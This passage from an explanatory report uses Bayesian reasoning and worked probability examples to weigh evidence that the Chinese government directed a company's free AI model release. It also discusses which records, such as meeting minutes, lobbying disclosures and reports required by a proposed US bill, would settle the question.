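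The analyst first learns that a ministry has praised the release. Officials like to praise successful Chinese models, so suppose the chance of praise is 90 percent whether or not they directed the release. The likelihood ratio is 90/90, or 1, so the estimated probability that they directed it stays at 20 percent.

Next the analyst obtains an internal email showing that the company had planned to charge for the model but made it free a week after its managers met officials. Suppose the chance of finding such an email is 40 percent if the government directed the release and 10 percent if it did not, since the managers might have changed their minds that week for some other reason. The email is four times as likely if the government directed the release, so the odds that it did rise from 1:4 to 1:1, and the analyst's estimate goes from 20 to 50 percent.

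In a hypothetical set of 100 releases like this one, the government directed 20, and such an email turns up for eight of those (40 percent). The government did not direct the other 80, and such an email turns up for eight of those as well (10 percent). The government therefore directed half of the 16 releases with an email.

Evidence that officials knew about the distillation would fall between the praise and the email in strength. A government that directs its companies' distillation will almost certainly know about it, say with 95 percent probability. But officials might well know without directing it, because the companies are prominent and people in the industry talk, so suppose that probability is 60 percent. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, which would raise a 20 percent estimate of government direction to about 28 percent. The agencies were only fairly confident that officials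 knew, so the real increase should be smaller.

Evidence can also lower the estimate. If the analyst found evidence four times as likely under commercial motives as under government aims, such as a forecast that a free release would bring in more paying customers than it lost, the estimate would fall from 20 to about 6 percent.

A second piece of evidence as strong as the email would raise the estimate from 50 to 80 percent, but only if it was independent of the first. Ten newspaper reports of one White House memo count as one piece of evidence. An analyst who counted each report separately could become nearly certain that Beijing was responsible while learning only what Kratsios wrote in the memo.

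### Records that would settle direction

Most of what the public knows about officials' instructions to Chinese companies comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The text of the instructions would be much better evidence, because it would show whether officials had ordered something, advised it or only asked about it. The regulator's reported message about the RTX Pro 6000D would be a good one to obtain first, since several companies apparently received it and their copies could be compared.

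The best evidence of whether a model release or a military contract followed government aims or commercial ones would be the company's plans from before and after its contact with officials, along with its own estimate of what changing them would cost. If the company planned a free release before any official mentioned one, the idea was its own. If it dropped a profitable plan soon after meeting officials and its staff recorded no commercial reason, government direction would be the best explanation. Minutes of the meeting could then show who proposed the change.

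The American equivalents would be the labs' internal discussions about their military-use rules in 2024 and early 2025, and any messages they exchanged with the Pentagon beforehand. Companies in the United States must also disclose their federal lobbying each quarter. The disclosures give little detail, but they can show that a company pressed for a policy before the government adopted it. China has no comparable public register, so outsiders seldom learn what Chinese companies ask of their government, and may credit officials with ideas that came from a company.

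A bill in Congress could produce some of the missing evidence on distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026, would require the executive branch to identify the companies responsible and document any "material assistance" from foreign governments, according to Just Security. The executive branch would also have to report to Congress every year for three years. Evidence of assistance would not prove that a government directed a company's conduct, though, because a lab can accept a subsidised data centre and use it for whatever it likes. To show direction, the reports would also have to establish what officials had asked for in return.
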